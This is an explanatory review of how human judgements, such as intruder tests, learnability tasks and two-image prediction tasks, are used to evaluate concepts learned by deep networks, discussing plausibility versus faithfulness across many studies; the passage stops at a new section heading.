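# Do learned concepts match human perception? How human judgements are used to evaluate concepts in deep networks

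## What it means for a learned concept to match human perception

A deep network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Training pushes these numbers towards values that help with the task, but nobody assigns them meanings, so interpretability researchers look for meanings afterwards. A *learned concept* is a part of the network's internal activity that they treat as representing one thing, such as wheels or fur. They usually show it to people as a small set of images or text passages, often with a name.

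*Human-perception consistency* is the degree to which people see a concept's examples as one thing and can tell which new inputs belong with them. It matters because a concept that nobody recognises can't help anyone understand the network. But people recognise things very readily, so a set of pictures can look like "wheels" to everyone while the network responds to, or relies on, something else.

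Researchers have not agreed on what a concept is. Among the definitions that *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) collects, the most common admits any notion that natural language can describe, while another requires a feature that is important to the model's decision. The second definition is awkward for testing because it assumes that the feature is important, which is what the test should find out. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) define a concept more neutrally, as a function that takes an input and returns a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the concept is present. They write the model as $f = g \circ h$, where $h$ turns the input into internal activations and $g$ turns those activations into a prediction. The concept is computed from the output of $h$ and does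 not involve $g$. People can therefore define a concept, display it and agree on it without learning anything about what the rest of the network does with it.

### The forms a concept takes

The simplest candidate for a learned concept is a single neuron, or a channel, which applies one detector at every position in an image. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the broader term *unit* for any single number that the network computes from its input. Neurons are convenient, but they often don't correspond one-to-one with concepts. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows a neuron in the image classifier GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Such mixing is usually called polysemanticity. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) also describes the opposite problem, in which several neurons represent the same concept.

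A *direction* is a weighted combination of neurons. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe the standard way to find a concept's direction, which dates from a 2018 method called TCAV. For stripes, a person collects examples with and without them, records the network's activations for both sets, and fits a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to that boundary is the "stripes" concept. But directions can look meaningful by accident. In *Feature Visualization*, random directions often seemed interpretable, though less often than single neurons did.

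TCAV requires a person to choose the concept first. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) removed that step with an algorithm called ACE. ACE takes about 50 images of one class and cuts each into segments at three resolutions. It enlarges every segment to the network's normal input size, passes it through the classifier, and groups segments whose activations lie close together. Each group is treated as a concept, such as a cluster of tyre segments from pictures of police vans. ACE discards segments that fit their cluster badly, so people see only the ones that fit well.

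Each ACE cluster belongs to a single class. More recent work often uses a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct activations by combining a few active parts, called latents. It approximates an activation $x$ as $uV$, where the rows of $V$ are the available directions and $u$ holds their strengths, nearly all of which are zero. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs with 8,192 or 16,384 latents, of which only 8, 16 or 32 can be active at each position in an image. Different classes share these latents, so one "wheel" latent can be used for every vehicle.

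Some classifiers contain concepts by design. A *prototype network* compares parts of an image with stored example parts and classifies the image based on the similarities. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "has a red wing", and then predicts the class from those. Training each unit to fit a concept named in advance gives the designer control, which *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) finds missing when a model discovers concepts without labels. But training on a label does not guarantee that the model learns exactly the named concept. In the framework of Kůr and colleagues, some relatives of the bottleneck model pass on a vector for each concept, and that vector can carry predictive information that the named concept does not contain.

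### What people get to look at

People can't view a unit's response to every possible image, so every study chooses what to show them. The default is a set of *top-activating examples*, the inputs from a dataset that make the unit respond most strongly. This assumes that a few examples are enough for people to identify the concept, and *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) states this assumption openly. A heatmap narrows down what the concept could be by marking the pixels that contributed to the response.

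Heatmaps can also be wrong, because many methods only approximate how much each pixel contributes to a concept's activation. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built their network so that these contributions add up exactly to the activation. They then asked 38 volunteers to rate concepts for interpretability on a five-point scale, with and without the heatmap. Ratings were higher on average with the heatmap, by about half a point for concepts in early layers and by 2.5 points for one concept, upward-facing curves. But the plotted comparison covers concepts that scored 2.5 or less on images alone, and concepts picked for low scores tend to score higher when rated again, so some of the gain may be chance.

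*Feature visualization* makes a synthetic image instead. The procedure starts from random noise, works out how each pixel should change to increase the unit's response, makes a small change, and repeats. Without constraints, it tends to produce high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing recognisable, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking pictures. Optimisation can separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs. It can also mislead. For one GoogLeNet unit in *Feature Visualization*, a single optimised image contains eyes and downward curves, which suggests that the unit responds to the top of a dog's head. Several deliberately varied images suggest that it responds to fur texture. The dataset examples broadly support this, and include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur.

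Finally, a concept's name may come from the viewer, a training label or a program. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran an automatic naming tool on six latents involved in a network's misclassification of a basketball picture as volleyball. Some of the tool's suggestions fit, such as "balls" and "jerseys". But for a latent that the researchers read as "limbs", the best of its top three suggestions was "flexible".

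### Three properties and three claims

Ghorbani and colleagues thought it too difficult to define a concept precisely, so they listed desirable properties instead. *Meaningfulness* requires that an example make sense on its own, like a patch of texture but unlike a single pixel, and that different people attach similar meanings to it. *Coherency* requires that the examples look alike to people and differ from the examples of other concepts. *Importance* requires that predicting a class correctly depend on the concept being present.

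The 2019 tests used human experiments to assess whether concepts were meaningful and coherent to people, and removed concepts from images to assess their importance to the classifier, Inception-V3. Removing the five most important concepts caused it to misclassify more than 80% of the images it had got right. The most important concepts were not always the ones people would expect. For basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images the researchers inspected contained a jersey.

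These properties suit a cluster, where the examples more or less are the concept. A unit is different, because it produces a response to every input anyone could feed in, and the examples on the screen are a tiny selection. People who look at that selection and call the unit "wheel" may be making any of three claims:

- the coherence claim: people see the examples as one thing;
- the prediction claim: people can predict the unit's response to new inputs;
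- the use claim: the model uses the concept as its name suggests.

Intruder tests, in which people pick the one example that does not belong, provide evidence about the coherence claim, as do ratings and agreement about names. In its user study of a bottleneck model for images, *Show and Tell* (2025) asked participants to what extent a set of images shared a common semantic concept. A high rating is evidence about how those viewers saw those images, but not yet about the thousands of images that nobody was shown.

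Testing the prediction claim requires new inputs with known answers. Typically, people choose between two unfamiliar images, and the unit's recorded response determines which choice is correct. The inputs should include some that do not activate the unit, as an example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows. Of six pictures, two show dogs and the others show a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit responds only to the dogs and the cat. "Pet" describes the unit correctly, but "animal" also fits every picture that activates it, so both names would score perfectly if only those pictures were checked. Intersection over union, which divides the number of pictures that have both the response and the concept by the number that have either, is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal". *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites as common practice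 a criterion that runs in the opposite direction, under which a neuron represents a concept if its activation can successfully classify that concept.

Testing whether a network uses a concept requires an *intervention*, a deliberate change to an input or an internal unit to see how the output changes. This is because a network can contain information that it never uses, a distinction that *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) takes from causal mediation analysis. *FACE* (2025) measures how far accuracy falls as the most important concepts are removed from the internal representation, and how fast it recovers as they are added back.

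A concept can affect a model's prediction without fully accounting for it. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that reports whether an odd number of coins landed heads. Every coin affects the answer, but knowing all the coins except one leaves you guessing at random. Yeh and colleagues' completeness score is 0 when the concepts allow only chance performance and 1 when they recover the model's full accuracy, so leaving out one coin lowers the score from 1 to 0.

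For concepts from an autoencoder, Kůr and colleagues derive a guarantee of a related kind:

$$\text{MCE} \le \text{FE} \le L_g \cdot \text{RE}$$

RE is the error in reconstructing the activations from the concepts, and FE is the resulting error in the model's outputs. $L_g$ limits how much the outputs can change for a given change in the activations. MCE is the lowest possible error when predicting the outputs from the concepts. If the autoencoder reconstructs the activations well, the concepts keep most of the information needed to produce the model's outputs. The inequality does not involve human judgement, so a set of concepts could satisfy it and still be unrecognisable to people.

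### Plausibility and faithfulness

In natural language processing, the standard source for this distinction is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which insists on separating two existing terms. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

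They worried that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it, may be worse off than a judge given no account. They also argued that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that when a heatmap looks odd, the viewer cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is faulty.

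An explanation can be useful without reflecting the model's reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats *utility*, whether an explanation helps users reach their goal, as a separate quality, and a hypothetical example from Jacovi and Goldberg shows why. In it, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reasons.

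The coherence claim is about plausibility and the use claim is about faithfulness. The prediction claim is harder to classify. People guess how the unit will respond, but their opinion of the explanation doesn't affect the result, because each guess is checked against the unit's actual response. Success therefore shows that the description is faithful to the unit, but not necessarily to the model's decision, which also depends on everything downstream.

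The contrast between plausibility and faithfulness also applies to recent work on model internals. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concerns systems that describe activations in words and then rebuild them from the description. A description such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news" is highly plausible but may still be unfaithful. The reverse can also happen, if the text becomes a code that allows perfect rebuilding but that no human can read. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, and it can vary between concepts in the same system. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) tested faithfulness by masking the image regions tied to each concept and measuring the change in response, and the results depended strongly on the concept.

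### An invented example: the "wheel" unit

Suppose an image classifier contains a unit that responds to wheels only when there is road beneath them. This unit is invented, but wheel detectors are plausible, since *Zoom In* (2020) describes a car detector composed from wheels and windows. The unit's nine top-activating examples show cars, buses and bicycles in the street, and the heatmap highlights the wheels. Everyone who looks at them says "wheel". If a picture of a dog is added to the set, everyone spots it, so the coherence claim passes the test.

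Now give those people 100 new photographs and ask which ones will activate the unit.

| New photographs | Number | People predict | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels with road beneath them | 40 | response | response |
| Wheels without road (a bicycle on a garage wall, a cart in a field) | 10 | response | no response |
| No wheels | 50 | no response | no response |

People are right on 90 of the 100 photographs, which many studies would report as a success, but they are wrong on all ten that distinguish "wheel" from "wheel on a road". Only a test that includes such photographs will reveal that the prediction claim fails. If the test contained only street scenes and pictures without wheels, people would score 100%.

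Testing the use claim also requires knowing what the later layers do. Suppose they raise the score for "van" whenever the unit responds. Switching the unit off then lowers the score for vans, so the network does use the unit, and the concept has all three properties of 2019: it is meaningful, coherent and important. But when the road is painted out and the wheels are left alone, the unit stops responding and the "van" score falls. Restoring the unit's old value restores the score, which shows that the change in the unit caused the fall. A network that used this unit to register wheels, as its name suggests, would not behave like that, so the use claim fails.

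Renaming the unit to "wheel on a road" would fix both failures without changing any of the pictures in the display. A viewer could not have told from the nine top examples that the new name was needed, because all nine contain a road.

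## Finding the odd one out and learning a concept from examples

In a simple *intruder test*, people try to find the picture that doesn't belong, such as a dog among nine wheels. The pictures appear in random order. The intruder is easy to find if the other pictures appear to show the same thing. Otherwise, participants have to guess, and their chance of being right depends on the number of pictures shown.

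### From word lists to images

The odd-one-out test comes from research on topic models, statistical models that describe each document in a collection as a mixture of topics. A topic gives every word in the vocabulary a probability, so a topic about cinema makes "film" and "director" likely. Researchers used to print each topic's most probable words and leave readers to see that they made sense. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) turned this informal check into a task with a right answer.

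Each trial used the five most probable words from a randomly chosen topic and one intruder, a word with a low probability in that topic but a high probability in another. Requiring a high probability in another topic kept out rare words, which people might pick just for being rare. A participant then saw the six words in random order and picked the intruder. Most people choose *apple* from *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*, but their answers vary for *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire* because the words have no clear theme.

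A topic's score is the fraction of participants who find the intruder:

$$\text{MP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}(i_s = \omega)$$

Here $\omega$ is the intruder, $i_s$ is the word that participant $s$ chose, and $S$ is the number of participants. Someone guessing among six words would be right 1/6 of the time, or about 17%. Eight paid online workers did each trial, so if all of them guessed, four or more would still be right about 3% of the time. In a study of several hundred topics, this will happen occasionally.

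A score can also fall below the guessing rate. For one topic of mostly political words from the *New York Times*, 87.5% of participants chose "taxis" as the odd one out, although the model had ranked it among the topic's top words. A low score can therefore mean either that the words have no theme or that they have an obvious theme with one exception. Telling these cases apart requires looking at which wrong answers participants chose.

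Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model generally predicted unseen documents best, but its topics scored worst when people judged them. They suggested that because this model finds related topics, an intruder might come from a neighbouring topic and be hard to spot. If so, the intruders explain part of the low score, and the topics themselves may have been fine. Every later version of the test has the same problem.

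### The human experiments on ACE

The same procedure can be used with images instead of words. Ghorbani and colleagues used it in 2019 to check ACE, their method for clustering image segments into concepts. Thirty people each answered four practice questions and then 30 others, 15 using ACE's clusters and 15 using concepts that people had labelled by hand in an existing dataset. Every question showed six images, so guessing would give an average of 2.5 correct answers out of 15. Participants averaged 14.9 for ACE's concepts and 14.6 for the hand-labelled ones.

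Over 450 answers of each kind, those averages amount to about three errors for ACE's concepts and 12 for the hand-labelled ones. One or two confusing questions could account for the difference, so it doesn't show that ACE's concepts are more coherent. The test has a *ceiling effect*, meaning it is so easy that nearly everyone gets nearly everything right, and it can't distinguish good concepts from very good ones.

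The test was easy because the method builds clusters to look alike. Ghorbani and colleagues clustered segments by the distance between their activations because earlier research had found that this distance matches how similar images look to people. The participants confirmed that the clusters do look alike. This is a useful check, since the clustering could have failed, but it provides little information about the classifier. Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, so it should also form a coherent cluster, yet Ghorbani and colleagues found that it was unimportant for recognising police vans.

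People can also find an intruder by its colour without recognising anything in the other five images. A second experiment, again with 30 people, partly checked for this. In each of 15 scored questions, participants chose the more meaningful of two sets, one with four segments of the same concept and the other with four random segments from the same class. They chose the concept 95.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But comparing concepts with random segments is a weak test, because participants might well choose four matching brown patches over random segments too, even if nobody could say what the patches showed.

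Participants then described the chosen set in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words. For one set, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". Both descriptions fit the pictures, but they lead to different predictions about a photograph of someone seen from behind. So people can agree almost perfectly on which image is the odd one out while disagreeing about what the rest have in common.

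### What makes a trial easy or hard

Two studies from 2023 used similar tests on concepts that are directions in activation space. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) started from neurons that respond to unrelated things. They took the 100 images that activated a neuron most, clustered them by the whole layer's activations, and used the average of each cluster as a new direction. One neuron responded to both apples and sports scenes, and the method produced a direction for each.

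Eight participants, three of them experts, answered four intruder questions and got every one right. The intruder came from another concept found in the same neuron. The method splits a neuron's images where they are furthest apart, so some intruders would be easy to spot. For the apple neuron, a trial would put a sports scene among apples. Another neuron split into general underwater scenes and scuba divers, which would presumably be harder to tell apart. Four questions are too few to show how people would do on the rest.

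Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, found the perpendicular directions along which a whole layer's activations vary most, ranked them by their effect on the output, and split any that mixed several things. Thirty people saw four images from one concept and one from another, all masked to show only the regions that responded most. They found the intruder 88% of the time. In a separate task, more than 91% agreed with labels that other participants had proposed, and O'Mahony and colleagues reported 97% agreement with labels they supplied themselves. These agreement rates are much higher than ACE's 56%, but accepting a suggested word is easier than independently coming up with the same one.

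*CRAFT* (2022) used intruders that were closer to the concept. CRAFT takes crops from images of one class, breaks their activations into a few non-negative parts, and treats each part as a concept. Participants saw five crops from the same class, four showing one concept and one showing another. Using a single class removes some easy cues, because crops of a parachute's canopy and its harness may have the same sky behind them. The 36 machine learning experts found the intruder 70.19% of the time, compared with 61.08% for 37 people without that background.

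CRAFT can also split a concept into sub-concepts by repeating the process at an earlier layer. Experts scored 74.81% on sub-concepts and non-experts scored 67.03%. The improvement for experts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18), and the improvement for non-experts only just meets the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.043). In a second task, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which of the two suited it better. Experts and non-experts both chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. This result is weaker than it looks, because a narrower group of images resembling the crop will usually seem a better fit than a wider one.

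Text offers more control over the examples. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested latents from sparse autoencoders trained on SmolLM2, a small language model. Each trial contained four short texts that activated a latent, with the activating words highlighted, and one intruder that did not activate it. The intruder had about as many words highlighted, chosen at random, so that nobody could identify it by its lack of highlights. It came from texts that activated other latents, much as Chang and colleagues drew their intruders from the top words of other topics.

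Paulo and Belrose did the human trials themselves. Across 56 latents, they found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. They know this kind of data well, so newcomers might do worse. Each latent got only 10 to 20 trials on average, so the scores for individual latents are rough.

Their most useful design choice was to divide each latent's activations into ten bands by strength and draw all four activating texts in a trial from the same band. Accuracy averaged 78% in the strongest bands and was up to 20% higher in the strongest band than in the weakest. Showing only top-activating examples would therefore give a higher score for the same latents. But for the most interpretable latents, accuracy was above 75% even in the weakest bands.

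In a variant with a language model as the judge, all five texts activated the latent, but one came from a different range of activation strengths. The model found a weak text among the strongest ones 51% of the time, but found a strong text among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than the 20% expected from guessing. So for many latents, the weakly activating texts differ from the strong ones in content as well as strength, and a person who sees only the strong ones misses part of the concept.

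We can compare scores from trials with different numbers of items by estimating the fraction $k$ of trials on which people know the answer, assuming they guess on the rest. If guessing succeeds at rate $g$, the observed score is $p = k + (1-k)g$, so $k = (p-g)/(1-g)$.

| Study | Items shown | Source of the intruder | Correct | Adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | 6 images | a conceptually different image | 99% | 0.99 |
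| O'Mahony and colleagues | 5 images | another concept from the same neuron | 100% | 1.00 |
| Graziani and colleagues | 5 masked images | another concept | 88% | 0.85 |
| *CRAFT*, experts | 5 crops | another concept in the same class | 70% | 0.63 |
| *CRAFT*, non-experts | 5 crops | another concept in the same class | 61% | 0.51 |
| Paulo and Belrose | 5 texts | a text that activates other latents | 65% | 0.56 |

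The adjustment corrects for guessing but not for the choice of intruders, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. ACE's concepts scored higher than CRAFT's, but none of these studies tested ACE's concepts against intruders from the same class under the same conditions.

The CRAFT paper compared CRAFT with ACE on a different task. Participants studied images along with a classifier's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its decisions on new images. The score is their accuracy divided by that of people who got no explanation, so a score of 1 means that the explanation didn't help. For telling huskies from wolves, where the classifier had a bias to discover, CRAFT scored 1.53 and ACE scored 1.15. For identifying leaves, the scores were 1.15 and 1.05. For two species of fox, they were 0.87 and 0.78, which means that people did worse with either method than with no explanation.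 These were probably not the clusters that people had sorted so well in 2019, but the result is a reason to doubt that coherent concepts automatically help people understand a classifier.

### Learning a group from examples

People can find an intruder by noticing that some items match. For a concept to tell them anything about new images, they must also work out what else would match. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, treated the participant as a learner. Each participant saw ten images drawn at random from a group, then two new images, one from the group and one from outside it, and chose the one that fitted better without having to name the group. The group's *learnability*, which they also call its semantic coherence, is the probability that a person chooses correctly, compared with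 50% for guessing.

Laina and colleagues applied this to groups of images obtained without labels from two networks, SeLa and MoCo. SeLa sorts images into groups as it learns, while for MoCo they clustered the network's activations afterwards. Each network yielded 3,000 groups of images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 categories. To measure how well each group matched those categories, they calculated its purity, which is 1 when all its images have the same ImageNet label and falls as the labels become more mixed.

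The image from outside the group was either a random image or a *hard negative*, taken from the group whose average activations were most similar. The researchers also measured *describability* by replacing the ten example images with a short written description.

| Groups | Random negative | Hard negative | Description by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa, purity 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 55.3% | 84.2% |
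| SeLa, purity 0.6–0.7 | 99.7% | 63.2% | 97.0% |
| SeLa, purity 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 72.2% | 98.8% |
| MoCo, purity 0.3–0.4 | 89.8% | 56.8% | 78.3% |
| MoCo, purity 0.6–0.7 | 98.8% | 64.7% | 96.3% |
| MoCo, purity 0.9–1.0 | 99.2% | 74.8% | 98.5% |
| ImageNet categories | 99.0% | – | 95.6% |

People learned the groups in the middle rows, which have a purity of 0.6 to 0.7, almost perfectly from ten pictures. These groups don't match any ImageNet category well, so they would score poorly in a comparison with ImageNet's labels. For example, one SeLa group contained beach volleyball, while ImageNet has a single category for indoor and outdoor volleyball. A mismatch with existing labels is therefore poor evidence that a concept makes no sense to people.

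Hard negatives reduced the scores sharply, to barely above chance (55.3%) for the least pure SeLa groups. Laina and colleagues attribute this to the number of groups, which was three times the number of ImageNet categories. The networks had probably split some natural groups, so people could tell what a group showed but not which similar images it excluded. This is plausible, but the study has no hard-negative score for ImageNet's own categories. Scores might have dropped somewhat for these human-made categories too, because it is also hard to distinguish two similar terrier breeds after seeing ten photographs of one.

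Descriptions and examples fail on different groups of images. Describability was usually a little lower than learnability, even for ImageNet, where the description was just the category's name. In the least pure SeLa groups, however, describability was 12 points higher. Some of those groups consist of blurry or grainy photographs of varied subjects. People shown ten such images look for a common subject, whereas people given the description "low quality photo" know at once what to look for. The images were coherent in a way that people could understand but didn't notice from examples, so the intruder test would probably have counted the group as a failure.

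### Concepts that people don't yet have

One objection to the whole approach is that a network may have learned something real that people have never had a reason to notice, and it will look meaningless in a test based on quick recognition. Chang and colleagues ran into a mild form of this problem in 2009, when early versions of their task required too much encyclopaedic knowledge, so they removed proper nouns from their documents. A list of obscure place names can be a good topic, but only someone who knows the places will spot the intruder.

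Chess is a stronger test of the objection, because programs play it better than any person and it is relatively easy to check who is right. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (preprint 2023, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself without any human games. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and contains nothing irrelevant, so one way to show that something is a concept is to teach it to someone and see whether they get better at the task.

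The researchers searched AlphaZero's activations for directions associated with plans, which are deliberate sequences of moves. They kept only directions that were both new and teachable. To count as new, a direction had to contain information found in the activations for AlphaZero's own games but missing from those for human games. To count as teachable, it had to help another AI agent that had no prior knowledge of the concept. For each remaining direction, they chose chess positions that illustrated the concept and turned them into puzzles.

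Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best moves, studied AlphaZero's choices, and were tested again. 

The researchers compared how often four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move before and after seeing its solutions, and all four improved. In one position where most players would capture on the h-file with a rook, AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated such plans. Schut and colleagues observed that the new concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against usual human principles.

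Four people is a very small sample, and the study compares each player's later results only with their own earlier ones. Scores could rise because the players had practised this sort of puzzle, or because they had learned a general lesson, such as distrusting the obvious move when the puzzle comes from AlphaZero, without grasping the particular concept. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves for unrelated concepts would help to separate these explanations. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that a concept has to be familiar before people can learn it.

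Learnability seems a fairer standard than familiarity for finding out whether people can grasp a concept. Testing for familiarity penalises a network for detecting something new and favours concepts that resemble what the participants already know. But whether a concept can be learned depends partly on who is learning, how many examples they get and whether anyone tells them when they are wrong. Grandmasters are about the best chess students in the world, and ten photographs without feedback give people very little to learn from. With enough training, people might memorise a grouping that has no principle behind it, so the new examples have to be ones people can't classify from memory.

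It also still helps if a concept is already familiar. A doctor with only a few seconds to read an explanation can't stop to learn each concept in it, and nobody is going to study thousands of SAE latents the way the grandmasters studied chess positions.

Negative examples matter even more when a concept is unfamiliar, because people will assume it is the closest concept they already know. Someone who learns the invented "wheel" unit from ten street scenes will conclude that it responds to wheels, and will change their mind only if somebody shows them a counterexample, such as the bicycle on the garage wall, and tells them the answer.

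## Predicting when and where a unit responds

A counterexample like the bicycle on the garage wall teaches people something only if they can find out the right answer. For a unit, researchers can get the right answer by running the image through the network, so they can test the prediction claim on a large scale. The biggest prediction studies are far larger than any of the intruder tests.

### Choosing between two new images

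*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) introduced the task that later studies built on. A unit is one channel of GoogLeNet, and its response is the channel's average activation over the image. One side of the screen shows nine images that activate the unit very strongly, and the other shows nine that produce its lowest activations. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the range. Participants pick the one they think activates the unit more, rate their confidence, and then see the correct answer. Random guessing would be right half the time.

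The reference images at the sides were photographs in one version and feature visualizations in another, and a third version had no reference images. Ten people who knew this type of network did 45 trials of each version. They were right 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with feature visualizations, and close to 50% without reference images. With the same adjustment for guessing as in the intruder tests, they knew the answer in 84% of trials with photographs and 64% with feature visualizations. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

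This surprised the researchers, who had included photographs as a simple baseline and expected the synthetic images to do better. One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage, because the two images in the middle were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues answered that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural images. That seems right for everyday use, but synthetic images might still help more with unusual inputs.

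A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the example images shown. When people saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% for photographs and 64% for feature visualizations. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy was 91% for photographs and 72% for visualizations. The 13 participants with no background in neural networks did about as well as the experts, unlike the non-experts who sorted CRAFT's crops.

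Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could, to find the most that the images could help people. They took the two photographs in the middle from the extremes of a set of 50,000. Even so, when they reviewed the trials, they were often surprised by correct answers and couldn't explain how people had reached them. A few participants offered a clue, saying that if one of the two photographs obviously belonged with the weak images, they chose the other.

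### Hiding part of an image

A strongly activating photograph usually contains many things at once. Dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' faces, so choosing a photograph of a dog over one of a bridge doesn't show whether someone knows which of these features, eyes or faces, the unit responds to. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked participants which of two versions of the same photograph activated the unit more. To make the two versions, they covered part of a strongly activating photograph with a plain square, 40% as wide as the image, and tried every possible position. They kept the copies that produced the lowest and highest responses.

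Covering part of an image is an intervention, but the researchers measured its effect on the unit, not on the network's output. The task is therefore a stricter test of the prediction claim but doesn't test the use claim.

The experiment had 323 crowd workers, two experts and more than 12,000 trials. The results include only the 7,350 trials that passed the quality checks. Each crowd worker saw either no reference images or one of four kinds: photographs, feature visualizations, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. People with no reference images were right 60% of the time, compared with 66% to 68% for people with any of the four kinds.

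So seeing what activates the unit added only six to eight points, and some of that may not reflect any knowledge of the unit. Two rules that ignore the unit scored 63%: picking the copy in which the main object is still visible, and picking the copy in which the square covers the plainest area. Feature visualizations gave no clear advantage over photographs here, although they are supposed to be better at isolating the cause of a response.

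The task itself may partly explain the low accuracy. A square of fixed size can't neatly cover an eye, and in some pairs the two copies activated the unit almost equally. Accuracy tended to rise with the difference in activation. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, because the two experts, who had designed the task, scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers.

Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the 2020 task on the same crowdsourcing platform, with an overlapping set of units. Crowd workers scored 84% with photographs and 65% with feature visualizations. So people can often tell which of two different photographs activates a unit, but not which part of the photograph is responsible. For the invented "wheel" unit, a person would choose the street scene correctly but not know whether covering the road would change the unit's response.

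### Nine models and no gain from scale

Image models have become much larger since GoogLeNet appeared in 2014, and there were two reasons to hope that this had made their units easier to understand. Models trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's, so they might rely on things that people recognise. Larger models also have more units, so they have less need to represent several features with the same one.

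Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this hope on nine models, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about one million images and others on 400 million. Crowd workers did the two-choice task on 84 randomly selected units per model, with 30 people judging each unit.

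The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks. They excluded people who failed the practice trials or the deliberately obvious ones, who finished too quickly or too slowly, or who nearly always chose the image in the same position. They also excluded over 10,000 responses only because the same people had taken part before. They released everything, including the rejected responses, as ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability, a dataset covering 767 units.

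With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. No model's units were easier to predict than GoogLeNet's, and those of the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT), were slightly harder. Feature visualizations helped less than photographs for all seven models that had them. They helped more for a ResNet-50 network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input than for an ordinary ResNet-50, but even for the specially trained network, photographs were much more helpful.

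"No gain from scale" means no large gain. The researchers planned the study around a difference of ten percentage points, which they considered big enough to matter in practice, so they could easily have missed a true improvement of two or three points. But anyone hoping that making models larger would also make their units understandable would have expected a bigger improvement than that.

People's accuracy varied much more between units within a single model than between models. Zimmermann and colleagues found that accuracy was not reliably related to how concentrated a unit's activation was in one part of the image or to how rarely the unit was active, though they had expected both to make a unit easier to predict. Depth made a clear difference only in the two models trained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions. In those models, people did better on units from later layers.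 With 30 answers per unit, a score of 80% has a standard error of about seven points, so some of the apparent differences between units are noise.

### Moving away from the extremes

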